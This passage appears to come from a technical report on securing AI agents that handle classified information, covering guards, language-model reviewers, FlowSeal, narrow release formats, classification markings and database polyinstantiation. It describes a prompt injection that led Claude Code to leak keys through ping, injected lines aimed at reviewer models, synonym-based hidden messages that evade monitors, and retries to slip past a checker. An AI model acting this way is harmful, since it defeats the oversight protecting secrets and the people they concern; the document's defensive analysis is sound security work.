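A program can do more harm with a wider exemption, so Williams requires more evidence for programs with wider exemptions. Some systems kept exemptions narrow by giving a program two labels, one for the highest level it may read and one for the lowest level it may write. A program that sends the coalition email would have the labels Top Secret and Secret, so it could leak the intercept to the coalition staff but not to the press office. In the Army Secure Operating System, a program could write down only if the developers had allowed for this when they built the system and the process that started the program passed on the exemption. Most programs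 could never get an exemption. A harness could similarly let only one release tool write down, for one call at a time.

The proof only has to cover the program's security requirement, which Williams notes is usually much weaker than full correctness. The developers of a release tool need to show that each message is exactly the text someone approved, but not that it makes sense. Developers often skipped even this proof for programs that only administrators could run. Williams thinks that restriction was a weak excuse, because such a program can do more damage.

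*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that used an exemption nobody had examined. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it exempted `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable. Following an instruction hidden in a code file, the agent read secret keys and included them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server.

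### What a guard checks

A guard is a trusted subject that sits between two networks and controls which messages may cross. Guards are one kind of cross-domain solution. *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the web page of the NSA office that oversees these products, defines them as controlled interfaces for manually or automatically accessing or transferring information between security domains.

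When a message leaves a Top Secret network for a Secret one, a guard typically applies some combination of these checks:

- **Format.** The message must have the expected fields, and each field must have a permitted length and value. The guard may also rebuild a file from scratch, which removes comments, earlier drafts and other hidden content.
- **Dirty words.** The guard searches for codewords, project names and classification markings, and holds any message that contains one.
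- **Human review.** A person reads the message before it goes, either every time or when the automatic checks can't settle the matter.

Format checks work well for a ship's position report, which might consist of a ship number, coordinates and a time. They do little for the press paragraph, because almost any prose is valid in a text field. The word list doesn't help much either. It would pass "Shipping through the port may be slower next week", which contains no codeword, even if the agent could only have learned this from the intercept. If the list included "intercept", it would also block a sentence about a footballer who intercepted a pass. The reviewer is the remaining check, and she can catch the sentence about shipping only if she knows what the intercept says.

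### How the US approves these devices

NSA's office keeps a baseline list of approved cross-domain solutions. According to slides by CSIAC (2024), a Defense Department information centre, NSA also runs the government's testing programme for them, and a set of rules called Raise the Bar specifies how developers must design and build them. AFRL's *X-ARBITOR*, an announcement from the Air Force Research Laboratory, reports that the laboratory's transfer device went through months of security assessment before it was added to the list. The listing made it available for networks up to Top Secret with compartments.

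A device on the list still needs approval for each use. In an instruction amended in 2017, the DoD (2015) told its components to use a shared enterprise service if one met their needs. If none did, they could consider sharing another unit's device, installing one from the list or developing a new one. One official had to authorise the system, and a department-wide risk executive had to decide whether to allow the connection between the networks.

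The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) follows the same pattern. An Army office first confirms that the unit needs the cross domain solution. Two defence-wide bodies, the Defense Security/Cybersecurity Authorization Working Group and the Information Security Risk Management Committee, must then approve it before installation. The DoD calls the working group a "community jury" because a bad connection can put the department's other networks at risk. A U.S. Army memo (2025) on cross-domain transfers through the Army's cloud covers both directions, but not the main Top Secret intelligence network or special access programs.

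This process suits a device whose rules don't change after testing. Developers replace language models every few months, and changing the prompt can alter a model's behaviour. A guard that relied on a language model would need either a new assessment after each change or a different kind of assessment.

### The case for and against a language model

The strongest reason to use a language model is that it can judge meaning. Given the intercept and the sentence about slower shipping, it may well detect that the sentence gives away the plan. It can also read every message without getting tired. *GIF* (2026) tests such a design, in which software estimates how much each labelled part of the input influenced the output, and a language model uses these estimates to allow or deny an action. The estimates alone would be a poor basis for a decision, because a harmless sentence can draw heavily on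 a secret document and a revealing one only slightly.

Agencies have no proof that human reviewers are reliable either, so an agency might accept a model that makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers do. But if every guard used the same model, they would all make the same mistakes. An attacker with access to that model could also try thousands of phrasings in private and use only the one that passes.

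Verification is a harder problem. Developers can state precisely what a simple release tool must do and check that it does. For a language model, they would have to show that the text it approves reveals nothing about the intercept, and nobody knows how to state that condition precisely for ordinary prose, let alone prove it.

A reviewing model would also be open to prompt injection, because it has to read the draft. A malicious web page that has taken over the drafting agent could make the agent add a line addressed to the reviewer. Giving the reviewer a separate context window keeps out the web page, but the reviewer would still read the added line in the draft.

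If the model also writes the text, it can encode information in innocent-looking wording, as the experiments with hidden words and numbers showed. If a paragraph has 30 places where either of two synonyms would fit, the choice of synonyms can carry 30 bits, and a reviewer who checks only the paragraph's meaning would find nothing wrong.

Some recent designs therefore don't let the model approve anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* excludes the model from the trusted computing base, the set of components that security depends on, and treats it as a possible attacker of them. *APPA* (2026) also excludes the model, but includes registered programs that clean data or check its format. In *Agent libOS* (2026), classifiers that judge meaning can veto a release or refer it for a further decision, but can't approve one.

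A language model on a classified system should probably be able to block a release but not approve one. A model limited to blocking can't release classified material by mistake, and it may catch a sentence that a word list missed. Fixed rules can approve messages in simple formats, and a person has to approve the rest. This saves the reviewer less work than letting the model approve messages would.

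### FlowSeal, which lets a language model approve

FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026), gives a language model more authority. It protects a personal assistant that holds someone's private records and receives requests from outsiders. The researchers first devised three attacks that need no prompt injection:

- The attacker shares a page and asks the agent to fill in its section, so that disclosure looks like ordinary teamwork.
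- The attacker lists true and invented facts and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. Whatever the agent leaves must be true.
- The attacker makes the request by email but has the agent write the answer on a shared page, so that neither channel shows the whole exchange.

These attacks worked well against defences that rely on prompt instructions. One such defence required the model to follow a strict procedure for getting consent, but the model didn't recognise the attacks as requests for information and never started the procedure.

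FlowSeal puts the controls outside the agent's model:

1. The owner, or software using existing access lists, registers each sensitive record with the people who may receive it.
2. Software tracks which records the agent has read. A summary of two records needs permission for both.
3. When the agent tries to send or share something, an interceptor checks the recipient. It lets messages to trusted recipients through and blocks messages to untrusted ones.
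4. For any other recipient who lacks permission for some of the tracked records, a separate language model compares those records with the proposed text. It answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".
5. The agent can ask the owner for permission to share a record. If the owner agrees, the software adds the recipient to that record's permitted readers.

According to the proof, text derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the checking model wrongly answers "SAFE". The checking model is therefore a trusted subject, and the proof does not establish how often it makes mistakes.

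The experiment tested this in 105 scenarios, each run three times. The agent and the checker used DeepSeek-V3.2, and another DeepSeek model judged the results. The table compares FlowSeal with the consent procedure.

| Measure | Consent procedure in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Items leaked, shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Items leaked, deleting wrong entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Items leaked, two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |
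| Harmless tasks completed | 44.7% | 72.4% |

In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked 34.7% of the items when the agent used another prompt-based defence and none when it used FlowSeal.

The researchers also repeated the shared-page attack with the checking model's verdict replaced by a fixed answer. When the answer was always "SAFE", leakage rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. When it was always "BLOCKED", leakage was 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks, because in this setup the owners never answered requests for permission. The software therefore ensures that every message is checked, but telling harmful messages from harmless ones depends mostly on the language model.

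This is good evidence that a separate model can be a useful reviewer, but it is not enough for classified work. The researchers excluded prompt injection from their threat model, and they found that paraphrased secrets sometimes got past the checker. They also warn that an attacker could split a fact across several messages that each look harmless. In one trace, the checker passed a vague rewrite when the agent asked about it in advance, then blocked the same rewrite when the agent tried to post it.

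Such inconsistency gives an agent a reason to keep trying, and FlowSeal invites it to rewrite blocked text. If the checker wrongly passed 2% of leaking drafts, independently each time, an agent that tried ten versions would get one through with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

The leak rates in the table include the retries agents made in those runs. A hijacked agent could retry many more times, so a guard should limit how often an agent may resubmit a text.

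FlowSeal also did badly at permitted sharing. When the owner was willing to consent, it delivered the requested records in 32.7% of cases, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four prompt-based defences. This was mainly because its agent asked for consent less often.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* claims that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the language model and is therefore vulnerable to the same attacks. Costa and colleagues do not appear to have replied, but their FIDES paper, published more than a year earlier, contradicts the claim. The harness, not the model, checks the labels before each tool call, and *SPA* and *Agent libOS* describe FIDES the same way. The model chooses which variables to open, but opening one can only raise the model's label, so an attacker can't lower it by confusing the model.

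The FlowSeal paper did not test its attacks on FIDES, which it says could not be plugged into its benchmark. If the agent had read the private records, its later instructions to delete entries would carry the records' label. FIDES would then block those instructions, provided the policy treated deletion as sending information to everyone who can read the page. FIDES would also block a harmless edit at that point, whereas FlowSeal's checker could let it through.

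### What, who, where and when

Whoever approves a release also has to say exactly what the approval covers. Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands classified release policies by four dimensions, which *Agent libOS* summarises as what information is released, who may release it, where the release occurs and when. A policy for the press paragraph could look like this:

| Dimension | Rule for the press paragraph |
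|---|---|
| What | Only facts about the port that appear on the public web page |
| Who | An official with authority over the classified sources |
| Where | Only through the release tool, and only to the press office |
| When | Once, after approval, while the text and its sources remain unchanged |

The first rule is the hardest to enforce because the intercept can influence which facts are chosen even if every fact in the paragraph comes from the web page, as with the port dropped from the list of routes. If an agent that has not seen the intercept writes the paragraph from the web page alone, the text needs no downgrading.

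Under the executive order on classification, the official who classified the information may downgrade it, and so may that official's successor, that official's supervisor, or someone with delegated authority. The analyst may have none of these roles, and an agent working for her has no more authority than she does. The "who" dimension also covers anyone who can influence the decision. Costa and colleagues point out that one can assume a release was intentional if only trusted information led to it, a condition known as robust declassification. A release requested by an agent that has read the web page doesn't meet this condition, because the page's content could have led the agent to make the request.

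The rule about where information may be released matters because the agent has other ways to reach outsiders. A web search for "port closures next week" would reveal information to the search engine even if the press paragraph were harmless. A developer could write a separate policy for each tool, but as *SPA* notes, security then depends on every policy being correct and complete.

An approval should also be hard to reuse. *Agent libOS* ties each approval to a particular sender, recipient and text, to the versions of the sources and to the policy in force, and lets the agent use it only once. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) does this with a keyed digest, a short code that changes if any part of the request changes. A trusted program recomputes the code just before sending and refuses the request if the two codes don't match. If the agent gets approval to email the press office and then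 changes the recipient, the approval no longer works. These checks don't control what the recipient does with the text afterwards.

### Release through narrow formats

If an agency can't trust the model's prose, it can let the model fill in a form instead. Suppose the form has $k$ fields and field $i$ offers $n_i$ options. The completed form can carry at most

$$\log_2 n_1 + \log_2 n_2 + \dots + \log_2 n_k \ \text{bits}$$

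A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so twenty of them carry at most 20 bits, enough to single out one of $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possibilities. A field with eight options carries at most three bits, so ten of them carry at most 30 bits, enough to single out one of about 1.07 billion.

If a secret nine-digit number is equally likely to be any of a billion possibilities, a reader who has seen the twenty answers could guess it with a probability of at most about 1 in 950. The form with ten fields has enough room to give the reader the whole number.

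The limit holds even if a prompt injection controls the model completely, which makes it a stronger guarantee than any measured error rate. But it holds only if the harness fixes everything else about the form. If the model may leave fields blank, each field has nine options and the total rises to 31.7 bits. If the model may choose the order of the ten fields, it gains as much as 21.8 bits more, because there are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible orders. One form a day for a month could carry 900 bits, so the harness also has to limit the number of forms. When the agent sends them can carry information too.

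A release can do harm even when the number of bits it may carry is limited. A field for next week's port status with the options "open", "restricted" and "closed" carries less than 1.6 bits, but "closed" might be enough to reveal the plan, so someone still has to approve the questions on the form.

The coalition email suits this method fairly well. The model could choose a route, a delivery day and a cargo type from fixed lists, and ordinary software could put them into a standard message, so the model would not control the wording. The press office probably wants something more readable, which the fresh agent can write.

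In SecureClaw, Ma and Schmid use a restricted format earlier, between the protected data and the agent. Their gateway stores a sensitive document and gives the agent only a reference to it and a short summary. Fixed rules produce the summary without a language model. They keep up to eight fields or items at each level of the document, cut each text field at 512 characters, and replace details such as email addresses and account numbers with placeholders. In a benchmark of attacks on agents using GPT-4o-mini, information leaked in 3.2% of cases with SecureClaw and in 94.0% without it. On AgentDojo, SecureClaw reduced the share of tasks completed in the absence of attacks from 70.1% to 60.8%.

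These summaries are too large to count as narrow in the sense of the calculation above, since eight text fields of 512 characters each hold 4,096 characters, or several hundred words. The agent's model doesn't write the summary, so it can't hide a message there, but the fields could hold nearly all of a short intercept. An agency using this design would have to decide field by field what the agent may see.

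## Classification markings on text drafted by agents

Before anyone can approve the analyst's email for Secret readers, somebody has to decide that its contents are classified no higher than Secret. US agencies have detailed rules for this decision and record it in markings on the page. These markings use the same words as the labels a harness tracks, but people assign them on a different basis.

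### Original and derivative classification

An original classification decision is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. Under Executive Order 13526, only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can make one. An official might decide, for example, that the dates of military shipments through a certain port are Secret. Officials record these decisions in security classification guides, which list topics and give the level and duration of classification for each.

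Most people who write classified documents have no such authority. They do derivative classification, which means marking new text according to the classification of its sources or a classification guide. The order's definition includes paraphrasing and restating classified information, so it covers most of what an agent does with the logistics report.

ISOO (2026) confirmed in a March notice on AI that the order and its implementing regulation, 32 CFR 2001, also govern classified information on AI systems. The military's main manual is the Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012), numbered 5200.01. In January 2025 the department moved the rules on original classification and classification guides from the manual's first volume to a separate manual. The first volume still covers derivative classification. The volume on marking last changed in July 2020, according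 to *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list published under the department's new name, the Department of War.

A derivatively classified document needs these markings:

- A portion mark, such as (U), (S) or (TS), in front of each paragraph or heading.
- A banner line at the top and bottom, normally with the highest level of any portion.
- A "Classified by" line, which identifies the person who applied the markings.
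- A "Derived from" line, which names the source or guide. If there are several, it reads "Multiple Sources" and the writer attaches a list.
- A "Declassify on" line, with the latest date that applies to any of the sources.

The order also requires training at least every two years, with an emphasis on avoiding over-classification. Anyone who misses the training loses the authority to apply derivative markings until they complete it.

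### Three paragraphs from two sources

Suppose the analyst also wants a briefing for her own office, where everyone has a Top Secret clearance. The agent reads the Secret logistics report and the Top Secret intercept, then drafts three short paragraphs. With invented details, the finished document might look like this:

```
TOP SECRET

(U)  The port has two deep-water berths and a rail link.
(S)  Fuel shipments will arrive there on Tuesday and Thursday.
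(TS) An armed group plans to attack the port on Wednesday.

Classified by: J. Smith, Analyst
Derived from: Multiple Sources
Declassify on: 20511001

TOP SECRET
```

The opening paragraph is Unclassified even though it comes from a Secret report, because the report marks that passage (U). The sentence about fuel restates a passage marked (S), and the sentence about the attack restates the intercept. The banner is Top Secret only because of that last paragraph.

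A harness that tracks information flow instead gives all three paragraphs the same flow label, because both sources were in the context window when the agent wrote each one. The flow label is the join of the labels on everything the agent had read.

| Paragraph | Portion mark | Flow label |
|---|---|---|
| Berths and rail link | Unclassified | Top Secret |
| Fuel shipments | Secret | Top Secret |
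| Planned attack | Top Secret | Top Secret |

A paragraph's portion mark and flow label can differ and both be correct. The portion mark depends on what the paragraph contains, judged against a classification guide or the marks on its sources, while the flow label depends on what its author was exposed to. Agencies ignore exposure when a person is writing, so an analyst who has read a Top Secret intercept doesn't have to mark an unrelated email Top Secret.

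This difference matters when she copies the fuel paragraph into her email to the coalition staff. Under the classification rules, she has not downgraded anything, because the paragraph was Secret from the start. But under Bell-LaPadula, copying it moves text from a Top Secret session to a Secret reader, which only a trusted subject may do.

The stricter rule has some merit because an omission can also leak information. If the logistics report also listed a Wednesday shipment and the agent left it out because of the intercept, (S) would still be the correct portion mark for every word in the paragraph, and only the flow label would indicate the leak.

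Portion marks written by the model can also be manipulated, like the rest of its output. A malicious instruction in a source could make the agent put (U) in front of the sentence about the attack, and a guard that relies on markings would then pass it. When the agent copies text by reference, the harness can avoid this by carrying forward the source's own portion mark without using the model. It has to treat the model's marks on paraphrases as proposals.

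Keeping both labels would make sense. When they agree, the text goes to people who could have read all the sources, so a wrong mark does limited harm. When the portion mark is lower, someone should compare the text with its sources before it is released, which is roughly how workstation designers expected analysts to use information labels.

### Who classifies what an agent drafts

The order refers to "persons" who apply derivative markings and requires each to be identifiable by name and position or by a personal identifier. It does not require them to have written the text. If an analyst's agent drafts the briefing and proposes the markings, the natural reading is that the analyst becomes the derivative classifier when she accepts them. The agent cannot be listed on the "Classified by" line instead of her, because it has no position in the agency.

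ISOO's notice contains no rule on this. It deals mainly with which AI systems may hold classified information, and it prohibits staff from entering such information in any system connected to the internet. The analyst's agent therefore could not browse to the port's web page while holding the logistics report. Somebody would first have to copy the page onto the classified network.

Putting the analyst's name on the document makes her responsible for it, but it does not mean that she has reviewed it properly. To catch the missing Wednesday, she has to read the logistics report as well as the draft. If that takes her five minutes a page, she can check 96 pages in an eight-hour day, and an agent could produce that many in a morning. She will probably end up checking only that each paragraph has a plausible mark. She also has a reason to mark everything high, because marking a paragraph too low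 could end her career, while marking one too high rarely gets anyone into trouble.

Reviewing a sample would take less work than reviewing every document, but it mainly helps estimate the error rate. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 documents and marks 1% of them too low. A reviewer who reads a random 5% will find about five of the 100 mismarked documents. That is enough for a rough estimate, but the other 95 will have been released with markings that are too low.

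A better way to save the analyst's time is to finish fewer documents. 32 CFR 2001 has lighter rules for working papers, which are drafts that the writer expects to revise. They need a date and the highest classification of anything in them, but they don't need full markings until someone releases them outside the originating activity, files them permanently or keeps them for more than 180 days. A harness could mark an agent's notes and early drafts with their flow label, which is safe but often too high, and delete them within 180 days. The analyst would then review only the texts that other people will read.

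### The Pentagon's pilot of automated classification

The Defense Department plans to address the volume problem with its own AI-aided tools. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of such tools developed by the Air Force. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the Air Force secretary must deploy a limited version within 180 days, or by early April 2027. The under secretary for intelligence and security will oversee the pilot and issue supporting policies.

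In January 2023, The Defense Post's *Polysentry Receives US Air Force AI Data Management Contract* described an Air Force contract for software that would sort complex documents and tag them with classification markings. Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, argued for using language models in document classification in a 2025 speech covered in AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*.

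In his memo, Feinberg blames outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that burden security systems, keep data in separate "stovepipes" and delay the release of information to the public. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) also covers an Air Force request to industry, published in August, that described hundreds of officials with original classification authority working with archaic programs, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. At one minute a page, clearing that backlog would take about 1,300 people a year.

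If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions. This could mean either a current, searchable database of officials' decisions or software that makes the decisions. A database would help derivative classifiers, human or software, because they could look up the current rule instead of using an old guide. Software that made original decisions would conflict with the current order, which gives that authority only to officials. Lawrence describes the planned role as a responsibility historically reserved for people, which suggests the second reading, but the quoted phrase fits either.

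Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that the memo was right about over-classification and stovepipes. He thought automation could help, particularly in coalitions, where a slow review can keep information from partners who need it. In his view, most information isn't sensitive enough for a misclassification to be worrying. For the more sensitive information, he worried that an automated system could make mistakes faster than people do, without anyone noticing, and that an adversary might then get the information through an ally with weaker security. He also questioned how short the pilot seemed.

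The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models it would use. On November 24, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) described the department as rolling out a new system, which could mean anything from an announcement to working software.

### How accurately models assign levels

The most relevant published measurement comes from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the Defense Department. For their September 2025 report, *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, Gelbard and Hamilton trained models to predict the original level of declassified government documents. A scanned page may still contain the words "Top Secret", which would give away the answer, and they treated this as one of the problems to address.

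Their best results came from DeBERTa, a language model that reads text but doesn't generate it. Its recall for Top Secret was just over 70%, meaning that it found about seven in ten of the documents that officials had marked Top Secret. Since there is no higher level, it marked all the others too low. Its macro F1 score was 0.75. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a model's guesses for a level that are correct:

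$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The macro score averages $F_1$ over the levels with equal weight, so a model that misses the rare levels can't score well. Older machine-learning methods had similar overall accuracy but found fewer of the Top Secret documents.

Missing nearly three in ten Top Secret documents would be unacceptable for a system that released text by itself. But that rate is not a fair estimate of how an agent would do. DeBERTa had to infer the level from the text alone, whereas an agent drafting from marked sources can start from their portion marks and look up the guide. Gelbard and Hamilton suggest adding official guidance, perhaps by having the model retrieve it. However, an agent has to mark single paragraphs, which contain fewer clues than a whole document, and current secrets may not resemble those that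 officials have declassified.

The answers counted as correct in this test are also doubtful, as Gelbard and Hamilton acknowledge. They come from human classifiers, and the Air Force itself complains that human classifiers make many errors and over-classify. A model that learned to copy them perfectly would score well on the test while over-classifying too.

Models have scored higher on an easier task. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) trained an open model with 27 billion parameters to sort documents into seven categories, including medical, financial, confidential and safe. It correctly classified 95.0% of 1,000 synthetic documents, while commercial models given the same prompt scored 75.4% to 79.9%. But it did not have to distinguish Secret from Top Secret, and documents in the "confidential" category could contain classification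 markings as a clue. The open model scored 86.3% even before the extra training, which suggests that the commercial models' low scores were partly due to the shared prompt and output format. A second test on 500 documents, mostly from real public datasets, had no confidential category.

An agency using ACME or any similar system needs separate error rates for marks that are too high and marks that are too low, not just a single accuracy figure. A mark that is too high delays a coalition partner, while one that is too low can expose a source.

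### Unclassified facts that reveal a secret together

So far each paragraph has had a level of its own. Sometimes the secret exists only in the combination. Suppose an agent collects these facts from public pages:

- A local newspaper reports that a certain army unit leaves its base on October 2.
- A government tender asks for fuel for that unit, to be delivered to the port when it arrives.
- The port's notice board shows a berth reserved for a military ship on October 14.

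Paragraphs that are each unclassified can together reveal which unit is going where, and when. An agency may classify the compilation if that connection meets the usual standard for classification. A writer following Defense Department practice would then mark each paragraph (U), put SECRET in the banner and add an explanation, making the banner higher than any portion mark.

If a classification guide already covers the combination, marking it is an ordinary derivative classification decision. If the combination reveals something new, 32 CFR 2001 requires the writer to refer it to an official with original classification authority over the subject. An agent can do this only if it notices that the combination reveals something new. Flow labels don't help it notice, because all three sources are Unclassified.

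Agents are more likely than people to produce sensitive text by combining unclassified sources, because they can search and combine far more text. A model trained on a large unclassified collection carries the same risk. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes TRACLM, a family of models that an Army research centre trained on more than 4,300 unclassified publications. For the third version, another model turned this material into about 500,000 questions and answers. Checking each publication beforehand doesn't rule out a sensitive answer that draws on several of them.

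An agent with long-term memory can, over weeks, collect pieces of information that together reveal a secret. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark that measures this with personal data. In one example, a user asks an agent to note an appointment date. In another session the user mentions a booking code, and in a third the agent sees a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. When the user later asks for a packing list, the agent may mention the counselling even though the list doesn't require it.

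MemJoin has 288 invented cases like this one. The researchers checked that the full history revealed the sensitive fact and that no single session did. They gave each history to six memory systems, which stored it and later retrieved up to five items for an ordinary task. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, then wrote the answer. It was told not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

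| What the model received | Answers for which the key facts were available | Cases disclosed | Disclosure rate when the facts were available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| MemGPT | 100.0% | 11.1% | 10.8% |
| Mem0 | 64.8% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| SimpleMem | 81.5% | 9.4% | 11.8% |
| MemoryBank | 98.4% | 8.7% | 10.8% |
| LangMem | 60.2% | 5.9% | 13.8% |
| Full history, no memory system | 100.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |

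LangMem appears safest mostly because it failed to deliver the key facts to the model in about 40% of trials. When the facts did reach the model, it disclosed the secret about as often as with the other systems. The model disclosed the most secrets when given the full history, but it also disclosed some with memory that it had kept with the full history. This was true of 15 of the 40 cases disclosed with A-Mem.

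The experiment establishes that an agent can join facts across sessions and state the result without being asked. The rates don't show how often an agent would reveal a classified compilation in practice, because Yang and colleagues planted a secret in every case and real work would contain fewer. The model was also weak, completing the assigned task in only 13.5% to 20.1% of cases with the memory systems. A more capable model might be better at keeping the secret or at putting it together.

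It also shows why checking notes one at a time doesn't work. When the agent saves the booking code, neither the directory entry nor the later task exists yet. With 1,000 notes in memory, there are 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, too many for anyone to review in advance. Searching for sensitive words is not enough either. In a separate test by Yang and colleagues, removing the identifiers that linked sessions, while leaving the service, place and date visible, could change whether the model stated the full secret.

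So the check has to cover the whole text and come when the agent has a finished text to send. Even then, a reader may combine facts from different messages. Wallin raised this problem about declassification, where an adversary can piece together a secret from separate releases. A reader could learn the berth date from one message yesterday and the name of the unit from another today, and both messages would pass as Unclassified. To catch this, the harness would have to record what it has sent each reader and compare every new draft with that record.

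## Different answers for users with different clearances

An assistant that serves a department has to answer questions from people with different clearances. When the true answer is Secret, even a refusal can reveal information to an uncleared user. Database designers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to build one database for users at several clearance levels.

### One flight with two cargoes

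Suppose a database lists military flights. Anyone can see that flight 212 exists, but the fact that it carries munitions is Secret. A clerk with no clearance sees an empty cargo field and tries to enter "medical supplies".

If the database refuses the entry, the clerk learns that the field already contains something he is not allowed to see. Such refusals are also a covert channel, because a Trojan horse running at Secret could add or delete cargoes to signal to an accomplice. If the database instead accepts the entry and overwrites the old one, an uncleared clerk has destroyed Secret data. The remaining option is to keep both:

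| Flight | Cargo | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | Medical supplies | Unclassified |
| 212 | Munitions | Secret |

The clerk sees only the first row, while an officer with a Secret clearance sees both. The SeaView database project coined the term "polyinstantiation" for this practice of keeping different versions of the same record for users at different levels. *Toward a Multilevel Secure Relational Data Model* (Jajodia and Sandhu, 1991) defines it as two or more rows with the same primary key, the field that normally identifies a row uniquely. Here the flight number is no longer enough to identify a row, so the database has to use the number and the label together.

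The same thing happens if the clerk makes his entry first and the officer then tries to change it to "munitions". Overwriting the clerk's row would be a write down. Raising the row's label to Secret would make it vanish from the clerk's screen, which would also leak information to him. Refusing the officer's entry would leak nothing, but then she could not record the real cargo.

### What the second row costs

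The officer can't tell from the table why there are two rows. The first might be a deliberate lie, a mistake by the clerk or a different flight that somebody gave the same number. Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues (1996), in *NCSC Technical Report*, use a database of starships to show how quickly this gets worse. One operator, logged in at Top Secret by mistake, records a Secret mission. A second operator, logged in at Secret, adds the same ship's new destination. Then somebody at Unclassified gives a supply ship the same name as a secret warship. The database now has five rows for three ships, and a commander who needs to know which ships are near an attack can't tell which rows to believe.

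An agent working for the officer would have the same trouble, because a search for flight 212 returns both cargoes. The model might report one of them, or tell her that the plane is carrying medical supplies and munitions. One research design that Blaustein and colleagues describe lets a query name the level whose version it wants:

```
SELECT Cargo FROM Flights
WHERE Flight = 212 BELIEVED BY U
```

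A harness could use queries like this to label each version before passing it to the model. The labels would show who believes each version, but still not why the versions differ.

The two rows can also diverge when one is updated. Suppose both give the destination as Cyprus, and the clerk changes his to Malta. The change should carry over to the officer's row if her row took its destination from his and kept the Unclassified label on that field, but not if she entered Cyprus herself at Secret. Only the field's label distinguishes the two cases, so a wrong label could leave her with an outdated destination.

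When fields have their own labels, the number of rows can grow too. In SeaView's original design, a Secret user who changed both the cargo and the destination would get four rows, one for every combination of old and new values. Two of them would describe flights nobody had planned. Changing five fields would produce 32 rows.

Rules about the data as a whole are the hardest to enforce when users see different answers. Suppose the plane can carry 20 tonnes and the munitions weigh 18. The clerk sees a nearly empty plane and books another 10 tonnes. Rejecting the booking reveals the hidden load, and accepting it overloads the plane. Blaustein and colleagues conclude that a database can't enforce such rules across levels if it strictly protects secrecy. They also report Qian's dissenting proposal to apply the rules when low data reaches high users, so the officer's view would omit the impossible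 booking. This keeps the officer's data consistent, but the clerk still believes the 10 tonnes will be shipped.

### Admitting that something is hidden

*Honest Databases That Can Keep Secrets* (Sandhu and Jajodia, 1991) proposed avoiding the second version. Its database has a value, "restricted", which is different from an empty field. The officer logs in at Unclassified and marks the cargo "restricted", then logs in at Secret and enters "munitions". When the clerk tries to enter a cargo, the database rejects the entry because of the "restricted" mark, which he can already see.

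The clerk can still infer that the cargo is classified, but a trusted person decided to let him know. A Trojan horse can't send messages by switching the mark on and off, because removing it requires a special privilege. Giving an agent that privilege would remove this safeguard, since a prompt injection could then make the agent change the marks.

| What the database does | What it costs |
|---|---|
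| Refuses the clerk's entry | Reveals the secret's existence and gives a Trojan horse a channel |
| Overwrites the Secret cargo | Destroys Secret data |
| Refuses all new Unclassified entries once the table holds a secret | Stops ordinary work |
| Shows "restricted" | Tells everyone which cargoes are classified |
| Keeps two rows | Leaves users unsure which is true, and breaks rules that span levels |

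If the flight's existence is secret, the agency can reserve a range of numbers for secret flights so that a clerk never picks a number one of them is using. It can also have a cleared person make every entry, which is slower.

British practice, as *Multilevel Security* describes it, is close to the "restricted" value. The system replies "classified" when a low user tries to see or change a high record. This is simpler to build than a system of false entries, but people see "classified" so often in their ordinary work that everyone tends to need the highest clearance.

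### Cover stories

Sometimes even the fact that a cargo is secret is worth hiding. The ground crew can see heavy crates going onto flight 212, and an empty cargo field or the word "restricted" may make them curious. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article in the NSA journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, gives the example of a plane that carries weapons but is said to carry food. The favoured approach in the United States was to have the person who entered the secret cargo also enter a false one, at the same time, for users at lower levels.

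A cover story in a database is therefore a polyinstantiated row that someone deliberately made false. In *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories* (1992), Sandhu and Jajodia described a design meant to allow such rows only for this purpose. It has a separate command for creating a second version, which works only for a user who can see both versions, and it allows at most one row per level for each flight. An officer who finds two cargoes then knows that the one at the lower level is a cover story rather than a typing error. Cuppens and Gabillon still considered polyinstantiation ambiguous for this purpose and proposed a different technique in *Cover Story Management* (2001).

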